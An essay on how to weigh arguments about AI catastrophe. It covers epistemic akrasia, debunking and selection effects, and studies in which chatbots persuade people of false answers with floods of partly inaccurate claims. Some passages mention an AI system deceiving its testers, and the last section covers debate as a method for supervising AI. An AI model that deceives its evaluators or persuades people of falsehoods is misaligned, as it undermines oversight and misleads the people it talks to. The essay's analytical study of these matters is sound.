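Horowitz allows that akrasia may be rational in a few unusual cases. The main one comes from *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson, 2013), which describes a clock with a single hand and no marks on its dial. In a common later version, Chloe looks at such a clock, whose hand jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20 minutes past. For simplicity, suppose that she can place the hand only to within one minute. She should then be certain that it is at 19, 20 or 21, but she can't tell which.

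But Chloe also knows how good her eyesight is. If the hand were at 19, she could rule out everything except 18, 19 and 20, so she would have no grounds for being certain that it was at 19, 20 or 21.

| Position of the hand | Positions her eyesight leaves open | Confidence she should have in "19, 20 or 21" |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18, 19, 20 | 67% |
| 20 | 19, 20, 21 | 100% |
| 21 | 20, 21, 22 | 67% |

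As far as Chloe can tell, the three positions are equally likely. So there is a two-thirds chance that she shouldn't be certain, and her best estimate of the right level of confidence is 78%. Yet she should be certain, because the hand is in fact at 20.

Williamson shows that the mismatch can be arbitrarily large. If Chloe can place the hand to within *h* positions on either side, her eyesight leaves 2*h* + 1 positions open, and her certainty is rational at only one of them. The probability that it is rational is therefore 1/(2*h* + 1), which is a third when *h* is 1 and less than 1% when *h* is 50. Williamson proves this first for knowledge and then extends it to rational belief. Smithies and Robert Stalnaker, among others, reject the set-up because they deny that a rational person can be unsure what their evidence is or what it supports.

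Even if Chloe is rational, her case gives little support to a reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%. In every row of the table the hand is at 19, 20 or 21, so the claim is true even where her evidence supports it less strongly, and the possibility that her evidence is weaker gives her no reason to doubt it. Evidence about AI is presumably different, because if a competent assessment of it would give 2% rather than 50%, that is a reason to think a catastrophe less likely. Horowitz would allow akrasia only where someone can expect their evidence to point away from the truth. Weatherson, and separately Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio, have argued that this condition is too narrow.

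Dorst (2018) gives a milder case in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, using his own paper as the example. He is confident of its thesis, that epistemic akrasia can be rational, because he thinks he has good arguments for it. But he has thought the same about his earlier papers, and all too often found later that their arguments weren't so good, so he suspects he shouldn't be confident this time either. Dorst argues that anyone who accepts this kind of self-doubt as rational has to accept some akrasia too. Carlsmith's misgivings about his own report put him in much the same position. Both writers think they might be overconfident, whereas the level-splitting reader at 50% thinks she probably is.

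In *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (2026), Christensen argues that akrasia can be rational. This goes further than his view of Connie, whose akrasia he saw as a breach of a genuine ideal. His example is Modini, a student whose confidence in one answer to Newcomb's problem drops from 95% to 75% when she learns how far experts disagree. Older students, whose judgement she has good reason to trust, then tell her that rational people ignore their own fallibility. She concludes that they are probably right and that her 75% is therefore probably irrational. She keeps it because she expects that ignoring her fallibility would make her beliefs less accurate. But Christensen argues that appealing to accuracy can't work as a general defence of akrasia.

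Modini's akrasia is the reverse of a level-splitter's. She has already adjusted her first-order belief to the higher-order evidence, but doubts the theory that recommends doing so. Someone can therefore agree that akrasia is sometimes rational and still think the reader at 50% should lower their credence.

### Correct beliefs and good habits

Several philosophers think the two sides are applying different standards, each legitimate. Miriam Schoenfield distinguishes the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who needs to leave the house at 10:30 and always runs late should plan to leave at 10. Leaving at 10:30 would be the better plan if they carried it out exactly, but they won't. Similarly, "Believe what the evidence supports" is an excellent plan for anyone who can carry it out perfectly.

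The thousand startling claims from the discussion of discounting show how much this can matter. The reader found 606 of them convincing, and 18 of those were true. One way to score the estimates is to average the squared gap between each estimate and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one), so lower scores are better. If the reader takes every convincing argument at face value and puts each claim at 50%, the score is 0.25. If the reader plans in advance to put each claim at 3%, the score is about 0.03.

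Horowitz objects that a plan such as "have a sandwich before reasoning" can work for reasons that have nothing to do with evidence. She adds that the best plan may differ from person to person, so Schoenfield's distinction may not yield a general defence of revising one's beliefs. These objections are problems for a theory of rationality, but less so for a reader who only wants a plan that suits them.

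Lasonen-Aarnio's *Enkrasia or evidentialism?* compares beliefs to penalty kicks. A kick can score even if the player used a technique that usually fails. Similarly, people who ignore the news that their evidence doesn't support a belief may happen to hold exactly the belief it does support. But their disposition is bad because it would mislead them in most similar cases. It looks especially bad because the news is easy to interpret. Working out what complicated evidence supports can be very hard, but anyone can see what to do on learning that a conclusion is unlikely given that evidence. In her earlier paper, she also called people who ignore such warnings unreasonable but not irrational. The reader at 50% could therefore have the right belief and still deserve criticism for the disposition that kept them there.

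Alex Worsnip separates responding to evidence from being coherent. Aisha can respond to her evidence by staying confident, or be coherent by lowering her confidence to match her doubts, but she can't do both. Lasonen-Aarnio finds it surprising that someone who responds perfectly to their reasons should count as irrational. She thinks bad dispositions explain what seems wrong with akrasia, so the explanation doesn't need a separate requirement of coherence.

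A reader deciding how seriously to take AI risk can't directly follow the standard of believing what the evidence supports, because applying it requires the judgement that is in doubt. They can aim for coherence, but they could achieve it either by dropping from 50% to about 12% or by staying at 50% and deciding that the evidence supports 50% after all. Schoenfield's plans and Lasonen-Aarnio's dispositions are more useful. Before opening the next book on AI, the reader can decide how far an argument of that kind should move them, and they can make a habit of reconsidering when someone competent reports a mistake. This takes their reliability into account, so it will usually lead to much the same estimate as a conciliatory view. A level-splitter who accepts this advice can still say that 50% may be the rational belief, but no longer bases any decisions on it.

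### Independent impressions

Some people who write about AI risk keep two figures like Lewis's, an independent impression and an all-things-considered belief, which can look like level-splitting. The convinced reader with nine peers at 2% had an independent impression of 50% and an all-things-considered belief of 7%.

A reader who keeps both figures believes only the 7%, and uses it to decide whether to change careers or which policies to support. The 50% is where the arguments alone would take them. A level-splitter would have them believe the 50% and act on it. Keeping two figures is therefore conciliatory, because other people's opinions have changed the reader's actual credence. It doesn't require akrasia either, since the reader can think their total evidence supports 7%.

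Lewis prefers people to publish the impression, so that others don't count the same opinion twice. If they don't, an outsider's estimate can depend heavily on who speaks first. Suppose five researchers have each studied the case for AI catastrophe separately. One has an impression of 50% and the other four have impressions of 2%, so the average is 11.6%. They announce their estimates one at a time, each averaging their own impression with all the figures announced so far. If the researcher at 50% goes first, the other four each announce 26%, and an outsider who averages the five announcements gets about 31%. If the researcher at 50% goes last, the first four announce 2%, the last announces 11.6%, and the outsider gets about 4%. The impressions are the same in both cases, but the outsider has counted the early ones several times.

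If the researchers also publish their impressions, anyone can work out the 11.6%, whatever order they spoke in. It helps if they say whether they have already allowed for their own fallibility. If someone cuts their figure from 50% to 3% because convincing arguments often mislead, and publishes only the 3%, the outsider may make the same cut again.

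## Debunking arguments about belief and disbelief in AI catastrophe

To make a debunking argument against a belief is to argue that the person would have formed it whether or not it was true. If that is the case for someone's independent impression of AI risk, the impression is worth little.

*When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* gives a standard form of the argument, which comes from the philosopher Guy Kahane:

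1. We believe a claim because of some process that doesn't track its truth. The process would have led us to believe the claim whether or not it was true.
2. If we learn that we would believe a claim whether or not it was true, we should give it up.
3. So we should give up this belief.

Suppose someone thinks that sunlight is extremely dangerous, then learns that they have a virus that makes people think so. Sunlight may still be dangerous, but their belief is no longer evidence that it is.

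The best-known debunking arguments are about morality. Sharon Street argues that evolution favoured moral attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not the attitudes were true. If moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks, evolution would have led us to them only by a remarkable coincidence. Street concludes that they aren't independent, while other philosophers conclude that we have no moral knowledge.

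The sunlight virus has a likelihood ratio of 1 because its hosts are equally likely to become convinced whether sunlight is dangerous or safe. Few of the causes that people cite in real disputes are that powerful. A salary or a circle of friends makes a belief more likely, but people can still respond somewhat to evidence, so learning about such an influence usually justifies a smaller change of mind than learning about the virus does.

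Beliefs about the future need a slightly different test, since a future catastrophe can't cause anyone's present belief. Astronomers' beliefs about the next eclipse are still well connected to the truth, because they depend on the present movements of the Earth and Moon, which will produce the eclipse. For AI, the equivalent facts include how training shapes a system's aims and how well people can detect and correct bad aims. A belief about AI catastrophe is suspect if the person would hold it whatever those facts were.

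### Possible and probable mistakes

Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. G. A. Cohen worried that he would have rejected the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths if he had gone to Harvard instead of Oxford. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) tries to explain when learning about such a cause should change a person's mind. Sometimes it should, because someone who learns that they were hypnotised into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine shouldn't go on believing it. But hardly any belief would survive if it always should.

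In her main example, volunteers watch a short video and then read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. The data so strongly convinces one volunteer that pets help that she buys a puppy for her grandmother, who hates animals. The experimenters then email her to say that half the volunteers saw a version of the video with hidden cues that pushed them towards this conclusion, and that everyone in that half reached it. They can't tell her which group she was in.

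The volunteer can't reassure herself by reasoning that pets do help, that she believes they do, and that she must therefore have been in the lucky group. But the experimenter may reasonably assume that nobody has planted cues in her own mind. Somebody might have, but she has no evidence of it, whereas the volunteer has learned that there was a 50% chance.

Being convinced should worry the volunteer further. Suppose 40 of 100 volunteers who see only the data are convinced, as are all 100 who see the cues. Then 100 of the 140 convinced volunteers saw the cues, so the chance that she did is about 71%.

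Vavova uses the difference between possible and probable mistakes to choose between two principles. Under the stricter one, people must revise a belief to the extent that they lack good independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. Under her own, they must revise it only to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they *are* mistaken. "Independent" means the same here as in Christensen's Independence principle.

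The stricter principle leads to general scepticism. Nobody can show that they aren't a brain in a vat, receiving false experiences from a machine, without relying on those same experiences, so everyone would have to doubt everything they have ever seen. White, in *You just believe that because*, suspects that worries such as Cohen's rest on a demand like this, and concludes that people must sometimes be entitled to trust their reasoning without independent evidence that it is reliable. Vavova thinks this is too permissive, because it would also let the volunteer trust her reading of the data. On her principle, we have no reason to revise our beliefs when a friend remarks that we might all be brains in vats, but we do have a good reason if the friend confesses to having tossed a coin to decide whether to put us in one.

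The stricter principle would also rule out every estimate of AI risk, including both 50% and the original 2%, because people can't show that they are good judges of unprecedented technology without relying on their judgement of it. Vavova's principle requires readers to change their estimate only when they have specific evidence of a mistake, such as signs that they saw a one-sided selection of arguments, and the size of the change depends on how strong that evidence is. Suppose a reader's estimate would be 50% if their conviction were sound and 2% if it were uninformative. A 30% chance that it is uninformative would lower the estimate to about 36%, and a 70% chance would lower it to about 16%.

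Schoenfield (2022) doubts that anyone can draw Vavova's line in a principled way. She argues that people who aim only for accurate beliefs can't justify letting some kinds of doubt, but not others, lower their confidence. She takes this to support a very permissive view of how people may respond to higher-order evidence. But readers who have already allowed for some general risk of error learn nothing new from a reminder that they could be wrong, while they do learn something from evidence that their sources were one-sided. That seems reason enough to treat the two differently in practice, even if Schoenfield is right that no deeper principle separates them.

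### How believers come to dominate the discussion

The main debunking argument against belief in AI catastrophe is about who stays in the discussion. The economist Philip Trammell sets out the general version in an essay, which *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes at length.

When people hear an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of philanthropic money or that Sikhism is true, they decide whether to look into it. How compelling they find the first arguments depends on the arguments' strength and some random error. Those who aren't impressed leave. The others raise their remaining objections, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and decide again whether to stay. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the subject well are believers. But only people who found the earlier arguments compelling heard the later ones. Trammell thinks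 that if people were picked at random and made to hear all the arguments, most would remain unconvinced.

He finds the pattern more disturbing when the case is a long chain of plausible steps. Suppose there are ten steps, and everyone who hears a step has an 80% chance of accepting it and leaves if they don't. Of 1,000 people who start, about 134 hear the last step and 107 accept it. The believers can truthfully say that 80% of the people who heard the whole case agree with them, although 89% of those who started rejected one of the steps. They can also say that, whichever step a sceptic rejected, 80% of the people who considered it accepted it. Both claims would be true even if the conclusion were false.

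Off-putting ideas can strengthen the filter. Noosphere89 quotes a writer called 1a3orn, who compares this to email scams whose absurd stories put off everyone except the people most likely to send money. If a movement has a few bad ideas that drive critics away early, or an abrasive leader whom few people can bear to read, its members will hear fewer refutations of their other beliefs. 1a3orn thinks this can happen whether or not they intend it.

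Sempere thinks this kind of selection is one of the best reasons to distrust high estimates of AI risk. He quotes a fellow forecaster from Samotsvety who compares AI safety to Christian apologetics, the defence of Christianity by argument. The forecaster guesses that most apologists, like most libertarians and Marxists, honestly feel they have the better arguments. They have a page that answers all the common objections, and their opponents haven't heard of the objections to their own position. But far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so even a fair-minded newcomer would find the available arguments slanted in its favour.

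Similarly, someone whose first reaction to the AI argument is that the chance can't be more than one in a million is unlikely to spend years as a professional critic of it. Sempere mentions neuroscientists who think that scaling up present systems won't produce the relevant abilities, and engineers who find progress slow. AI safety researchers would probably have good answers to objections that such people came up with on the spot, but the contest might be much closer if the skeptics had worked on their objections for years. Sempere adds that some advocates say they can convince almost anyone, but only one at a time, because each person has different objections. In those conversations, an advocate who has spent years answering objections meets someone who is thinking of theirs for the first time.

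A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 50 points in favour of expecting AI catastrophe and 500 against, all independent and equally strong, and writers have found 25 of the 50 but only 5 of the 500. A newcomer then sees five times as many points for catastrophe as against it. If each point has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, a newcomer who starts at 2% would move to 44% after hearing the 30 known points, but almost to zero after hearing all 550.

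The newcomer can't count the points nobody has found, and has to guess how thoroughly people have looked. The table assumes writers have found half of the points in favour.

| Share of the points against that writers have found | Points against that exist | Where all the points on both sides would take 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 97% |
| 10% | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | 500 | almost 0% |

The newcomer has read the same 30 points in every row. Real considerations overlap and differ in strength, so the extremes are unrealistic. But an estimate made by adding up published arguments depends heavily on how hard people have searched for objections.

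Someone who knew the selection rates could correct for them without abandoning the subject. Vavova's *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* makes a similar point against people who debunk morality by appealing to evolution. Either the debunkers give us no reason to worry about our moral beliefs, or they give us a reason and we can correct our mistakes. Readers of arguments about AI are in a worse position, because they have good reason to think the selection is uneven but only a rough idea of how uneven.

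### Social pressure

Sempere also describes pressures he saw while involved with ESPR, a rationality camp for young people that the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran until 2019. He writes that taking people out of their normal lives for long periods makes them more receptive to strange ideas, "whether they are right or wrong", and that he is a bit freaked out by how far the camp did this. He quotes a CFAR co-founder, who had since left, as saying that CFAR's workshops had a mostly hidden aim of making people afraid of AI and possibly recruiting them to work on it.

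These are one participant's impressions and one former insider's accusation. Sempere says his experience has lowered his estimate, but he doesn't expect this to generalise. He also passes on an instructor's point that ESPR has separated from CFAR and tried to deal with these problems.

People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI industry and many safety researchers are based, often become more worried about AI. He also takes this as a sign of social pressure. He suspects that leading figures there treat arguments for high risk as the rational ones, which rewards people for being persuaded. But people who move there also talk to researchers who work with the most advanced systems, so they may simply have learned more. It would help to know whether people who move for reasons unrelated to AI become as worried, and whether those who leave become less worried.

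A person who became convinced at a residential camp is in much the same position as Vavova's volunteer. Someone who read a library book alone faced little social pressure, but the selection of arguments affects them too, because it influences what goes into the book.

### Motives for disbelief

Disbelief in AI catastrophe also has suspicious causes, most obviously money. The founders of Mechanize, who wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, aim to automate all work, and their business would be in trouble if governments and investors accepted the case for catastrophe. Carlsmith's worry about his salary and shares applies to other people at AI companies, who would also find it painful to conclude that they are putting everyone in danger.

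Career concerns can have the same effect, even without any money from AI companies. A young academic who writes about machines killing everyone may worry about how a hiring committee will react. An engineer who took the argument seriously might have to give up work they enjoy and are good at.

Other causes of disbelief would affect nearly everyone. Assuming that life will go on much as before is comfortable and requires no action. The idea of machines turning on humanity also sounds like a film plot, which makes it easy to dismiss without examining it. But films about killer robots would exist however training shaped an AI system's aims, so the resemblance is no evidence about real systems. A reader who started at 2% because the idea sounded silly can't treat 2% as the neutral figure to return to.

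White and Vavova disagree about why causes like these should worry us. White thinks the worry is really about disagreement. He considers a variation on Cohen's case in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it did have would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should be less confident, and says this is because other intelligent people would disagree with him. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but their beliefs would be no more reliable. On her account, if all humans found it hard to take unfamiliar disasters seriously, even unanimous confidence that AI was safe would be suspect.

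It can also be hard to tell which way a motive biases someone. An AI company might play down the danger to avoid regulation, or exaggerate it to make its products sound powerful. Vavova points out that people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected them. So the possibility that a company's public statements are biased is a reason to give them less weight, but not to believe the opposite.

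### How much the selection argument takes away

Defenders of the case for catastrophe reply that critics have had plenty of time to answer, since Yudkowsky has been publishing on the subject for more than two decades. People probably found the strongest points on both sides first, even if ten times as much effort went into looking for reasons to worry as for reasons to relax. The thousandth argument for catastrophe should therefore matter much less than the tenth. In the example of the 550 points, most of the 495 undiscovered objections would then be weak.

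This is a good reply to the idea that some decisive objection has escaped everyone. But time only helps if critics work on the subject, and Sempere complains that few of them do. A quick objection in a magazine column takes much less effort than Carlsmith's report.

Raemon, who commented on Noosphere89's post, used to discount the case for AI risk because it was complicated, and a clever person might have made it convincing even if it was false. Over four years, Raemon read the critics' replies, found that they didn't seem to understand the main points, and came to take the risk more seriously. Noosphere89 agrees that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim but thinks selection makes that evidence weak.

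Trammell's model supports Noosphere89's argument. Someone who rejects the third of ten steps and stops there will know little about the other seven, so their criticism will look ignorant to anyone who has studied all ten, even if they were right about the third. It would be stronger evidence for catastrophe if critics who had followed the whole argument still had no good objection. Raemon says that some more recent critics have engaged with most of the real points and still haven't made the risk seem small. That is better evidence, but it is one believer's assessment.

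True theories go through the same filter, since most people who hear a strange but correct idea also reject it early, and those who stay become its defenders. The forecaster whom Sempere quotes admits that the selection argument would apply to new scientific theories that later turned out to be right. He also remembers a large online collection of arguments for evolution and against creationism, which looked lopsided because evolution is true. Noosphere89 adds that in some fields a few people are so far ahead that a small, isolated group could be right while everyone else can't follow the reasoning. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell this group from one that had fooled itself.

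If most experts on a strange claim believe it, that is little evidence for the claim, because we would expect the same if it were false. It isn't evidence against the claim either. A reader who raised their probability of AI catastrophe from 2% to 10% just because most AI safety researchers are worried should move most of the way back. The correction should be smaller for someone who raised it after checking a particular step of the argument themselves, though they should still wonder which objections to that step they never saw.

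Debunking a belief also doesn't show that it is false. The person infected with the sunlight virus should rely on their other evidence, which may include a doctor's advice to wear sunscreen. Even if selection and social pressure had entirely produced the case for catastrophe, the reader would still have to consider whether people can reliably control systems more capable than themselves.

*The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* mentions Srinivasan's claim that debunking arguments always defeat themselves. This could happen with AI, because someone who dismisses the worry on the grounds that it came out of an online subculture is relying on their own beliefs about subcultures, and those beliefs have a history too. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a suspicious history is enough to discredit a belief. It is less serious on Vavova's principle, under which a history matters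 only when it gives good reason to think a mistake is likely.

### When both sides have suspect causes

People often use debunking to avoid listening to opponents. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines whether, and how often, people can rationally keep a belief by attributing biases to those who disagree. Believers in AI catastrophe can say that the sceptics work for AI companies, and sceptics can say that the believers all belong to the same social circle. Both claims may be true, but neither is evidence about how AI systems behave. To keep their own estimate on these grounds, each side would need reason to think that the other side's bias is worse than their own.

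Vavova's discussion of Cohen gives an example of such a reason. Suppose Cohen knew that students tend to adopt the views of charismatic teachers, and that Harvard's leading philosopher was very charismatic while Oxford's was dull. He could then trust his Oxford opinion more, because this reason doesn't depend on whether the disputed distinction is sound. A reader could also compare the money at stake for AI companies with the donations that safety organisations receive, and would probably conclude that the companies have the stronger financial motive. If Sempere is right about who works on detailed arguments full time, the selection of those arguments may well favour catastrophe. These biases don't simply cancel out, because they affect different kinds of evidence. The money is a reason to discount reassuring statements from people who profit from AI, and the selection is a reason to discount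 the number and polish of arguments for catastrophe.

Correcting only one side can give a very different estimate from correcting both. The reader with a 70% chance that their conviction tells them nothing ended up at about 16%, but that calculation used the original 2% without correcting it. Suppose the reader decides that they would have started at 10% without the comfort of normality and the association with films. Taken at face value, the argument's likelihood ratio of 49 would then raise their estimate to about 84%. Allowing for the same 70% chance gives about 32%, twice the earlier figure. The reader can't know that 10% is the right correction, but they have no better reason to leave the 2% uncorrected.

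Some evidence is harder to debunk from either direction. One kind is a statement that goes against the speaker's interests, since those interests don't explain it. An AI company's admission that its own system deceived its testers is stronger evidence than its assurance that another system is safe. Similarly, a safety researcher's report that a feared behaviour failed to appear is stronger evidence than another warning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began in 2000 with the aim of building advanced AI, and Yudkowsky decided only later that this was dangerous. The institute's original mission is a less plausible explanation for his change of mind than for his opinions since then. Experiments that people on both sides can repeat are better still, although a group's interests may affect which experiments it runs.

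Trammell's model also suggests avoiding the filter by paying randomly chosen people to study the whole case and the best objections to it. Their conclusions could still be wrong for other reasons, but doubters dropping out wouldn't skew them.

An individual reader can do something similar on a small scale. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* argues that people have a practical reason to investigate further in "gray cases", where they learn something worrying about where a belief came from but not enough to justify giving it up. A reader who heard about AI catastrophe from friends in AI safety could look for critics whom those friends never mention. Someone who works at an AI company could read Carlsmith's report before reading their colleagues' replies to it.

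## How often convincing arguments are false

Readers who distrust their own reaction to the case for AI catastrophe need to know how often false arguments convince people. The earlier calculations used invented figures for this rate, and their results depended almost entirely on those figures. Researchers have recently measured something close to this rate, mostly in studies of how persuasive chatbots are.

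### Why false ideas can feel clear

Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need some sign that they have thought about one for long enough. In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen suggests that they often rely on a feeling, and keep thinking while they are confused but stop once the matter seems clear. He offers this as a plausible hypothesis that would explain several known effects. Relying on the feeling is a sensible way to limit effort, but people can feel that they understand something when they don't. Someone who really understands a subject can easily classify new cases, see connections and produce explanations. A conspiracy theory gives its followers the same ease, and its inventors can design it to do so more freely because they don't need it to be accurate.

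Nobody has to intend the deception. At a university where Nguyen once worked, teachers entered test scores under official learning outcomes, and each class's results fed into the department's and then into the university's "Core Values". He could see exactly how his class supported the university's mission, whether or not the scores measured good teaching. Carlsmith's six probabilities have some of the same appeal, because anyone can multiply them and the resulting 5% feels more like a finished answer than the guesses that went into it. Made-up likelihood ratios have this appeal too.

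Nguyen compares clarity to sugar. People have learned to be suspicious of snacks that taste a little too good, and he thinks they should investigate harder when a system of thought explains everything effortlessly. This is useful advice about when to keep looking, but it doesn't separate true ideas from false ones, since the theory of evolution also explains a great deal with little effort.

Detail can also make a false story convincing. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because it includes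 a suspension. But the typical estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for a suspension alone. Psychologists call this the conjunction effect.

By the same logic, a story of an AI takeover with dates, laboratories and a stolen password is less likely than the bare claim that AI will take over, though it may well feel more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares partly avoid this problem by declining to say how humanity would lose. A detailed account of how engineers will catch each fault in time can mislead in the same way. The researcher Michael Nielsen remarks in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that good stories are often false and that the truth often makes a poor story.

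But the forecasters' mistake is also a reason to doubt low estimates. Those whose question didn't mention Poland may have given a low figure because they didn't think of it. Similarly, a reader who put the chance of AI catastrophe at 2% may have failed to imagine how it could happen. A detailed story could correct that, though it could also mislead them.

### Persuaders with true and false answers

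Researchers can test how well being convinced indicates that an answer is true by having persuaders argue for randomly chosen true and false answers and counting how often they succeed. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,242 people in the United States in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, while chatting with either another participant or the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers told the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders earned bonuses.

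Quiz takers gave the answer a human persuader wanted 85% of the time when it was true and 35% when it was false. With Claude, the figures were 89% and 46%. People already leaned towards the truth before anybody argued with them, which helps explain these gaps. Those who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Human persuaders raised accuracy to 78.0% when they argued for the right answer and lowered it to 62.4% when they argued for the wrong one, which averages to the same 70.2%. With Claude, the average was slightly lower, at about 69%. Persuaders who were as likely to argue for the wrong answer as the right one therefore changed many answers without making people more accurate overall.

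A third of the questions were about the near future, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks. Schoenegger and colleagues didn't know the answers when they ran the quiz, so they treated a continuation of the recent trend as the "true" answer, which turned out to be right for 14 of the 18 questions. Their results with and without these questions imply that human persuaders succeeded roughly 76% of the time when they argued for the trend and 50% of the time when they argued against it. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, compared with 3.2 for the factual questions. The gap is partly due to the trend sometimes being wrong, but people still seem to have found bad arguments about the future harder to resist than bad arguments about facts.

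*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation of a sceptic reading about AI, because it reports how often people changed their minds when an adviser disagreed with them. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the last of the four experiments, human advisers won people over 65% of the time when they were right and 33% of the time when they were wrong. The chatbot GPT-5 won people over 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. The pooled figures for chatbots across all four experiments were 81% and 71%, counting only conversations in which the adviser's record offered no clue about whether to trust it.

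| Persuader | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Likelihood ratio | 2% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, Schoenegger and colleagues | 85% | 35% | 2.4 | 4.7% |
| Claude, Schoenegger and colleagues | 89% | 46% | 1.9 | 3.8% |
| Humans, Jones and colleagues | 65% | 33% | 2.0 | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, Jones and colleagues | 78% | 63% | 1.2 | 2.5% |
| All chatbots, Jones and colleagues | 81% | 71% | 1.1 | 2.3% |

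The first two rows probably flatter the arguments, since they include people who would have given the same answer anyway.

Among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, the chatbots did about equally well arguing for true and false answers. Among those who were 90% confident, the chatbots succeeded about 77% of the time with true answers and 60% with false ones. Nearly all of this gap arose because people who were confident and right were harder to mislead. A reader who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 2% is 98% confident that there won't be one. That confidence ought to help them resist false arguments, but only if it comes from knowing something relevant.

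The results also depended on whether the human advisers believed what they were saying, since they sometimes had to argue against their own first answer. When they did, they succeeded 74% of the time if the answer they argued for was true and 26% if it was false, a likelihood ratio of 2.8. Advisers who agreed with the answer they argued for succeeded 56% of the time if it was true and 43% if it was false, a ratio of 1.3. These figures are rough because they come from 123 conversations. But most people on both sides who write about AI catastrophe presumably believe what they write, so the lower ratio is probably the better guide to their arguments.

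A mistake in an argument turned out to be a poor sign that its conclusion was false. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the right answer. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A reader who finds a similar mistake in a book about AI learns something about how careful the author was, but much less about whether AI is dangerous.

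People learned whom to trust when they were told the correct answers. In the third experiment, a chatbot that had been right about four questions then talked these people out of a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 21% for a chatbot that had been wrong four times. Among people who never heard the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they trusted the inaccurate chatbot at least as much as the accurate one. People judging arguments about AI catastrophe also can't learn the correct answer before deciding whom to believe.

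### Persuasion by quantity

Most political questions have no agreed right answer, but researchers can check the factual claims in arguments about them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims.

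Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies for making language models persuasive, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. In the conditions that the researchers estimated would persuade people most, the models made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The averages were fewer than six claims per conversation and 16% inaccurate.

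Models probably make more mistakes when they produce a lot of evidence quickly, and listeners respond to the amount without noticing the mistakes. The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by a second group with several of the same members, compared newer models with skilled humans. The AI systems moved people's opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters, including four world champions, and 4.7 for randomly chosen members of the public. In a separate test, the researchers measured how much more people gave to charity after a persuasive conversation than after an unrelated chat. The increase was more than three times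 as large with AI as with professional fundraisers. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

The number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between the groups of persuaders, while the number of *accurate* claims explained only 75%. How often a persuader said false things was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought they had lied or made things up. This suggests that people can't reliably notice when an argument rests on false information.

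People often encounter the case for AI catastrophe in a book, and the book's length may make the argument seem stronger than it is. The same is true of a long rebuttal. It may help readers to write down the two or three claims the conclusion depends on and ask whether those claims would have convinced them on their own.

A reader who went from 2% to 50% last week could also wait, since much of the change may disappear by itself. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Such a drop wouldn't show that the argument was bad, because people forget good reasons too.

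### Hearing both sides

Argument might favour the truth more when an opponent can reply. AI safety researchers have tested this because they hope people can supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves by having two of them argue for opposite answers. They usually compare this with "consultancy", in which the judge hears only one adviser.

Khan and colleagues reported an encouraging early result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debaters read a story and quoted from it, while judges who couldn't see the story answered questions about it. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises this and two similar experiments from 2023 and 2024. Judges were less accurate with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half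 the time than with a debate. With human advisers, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

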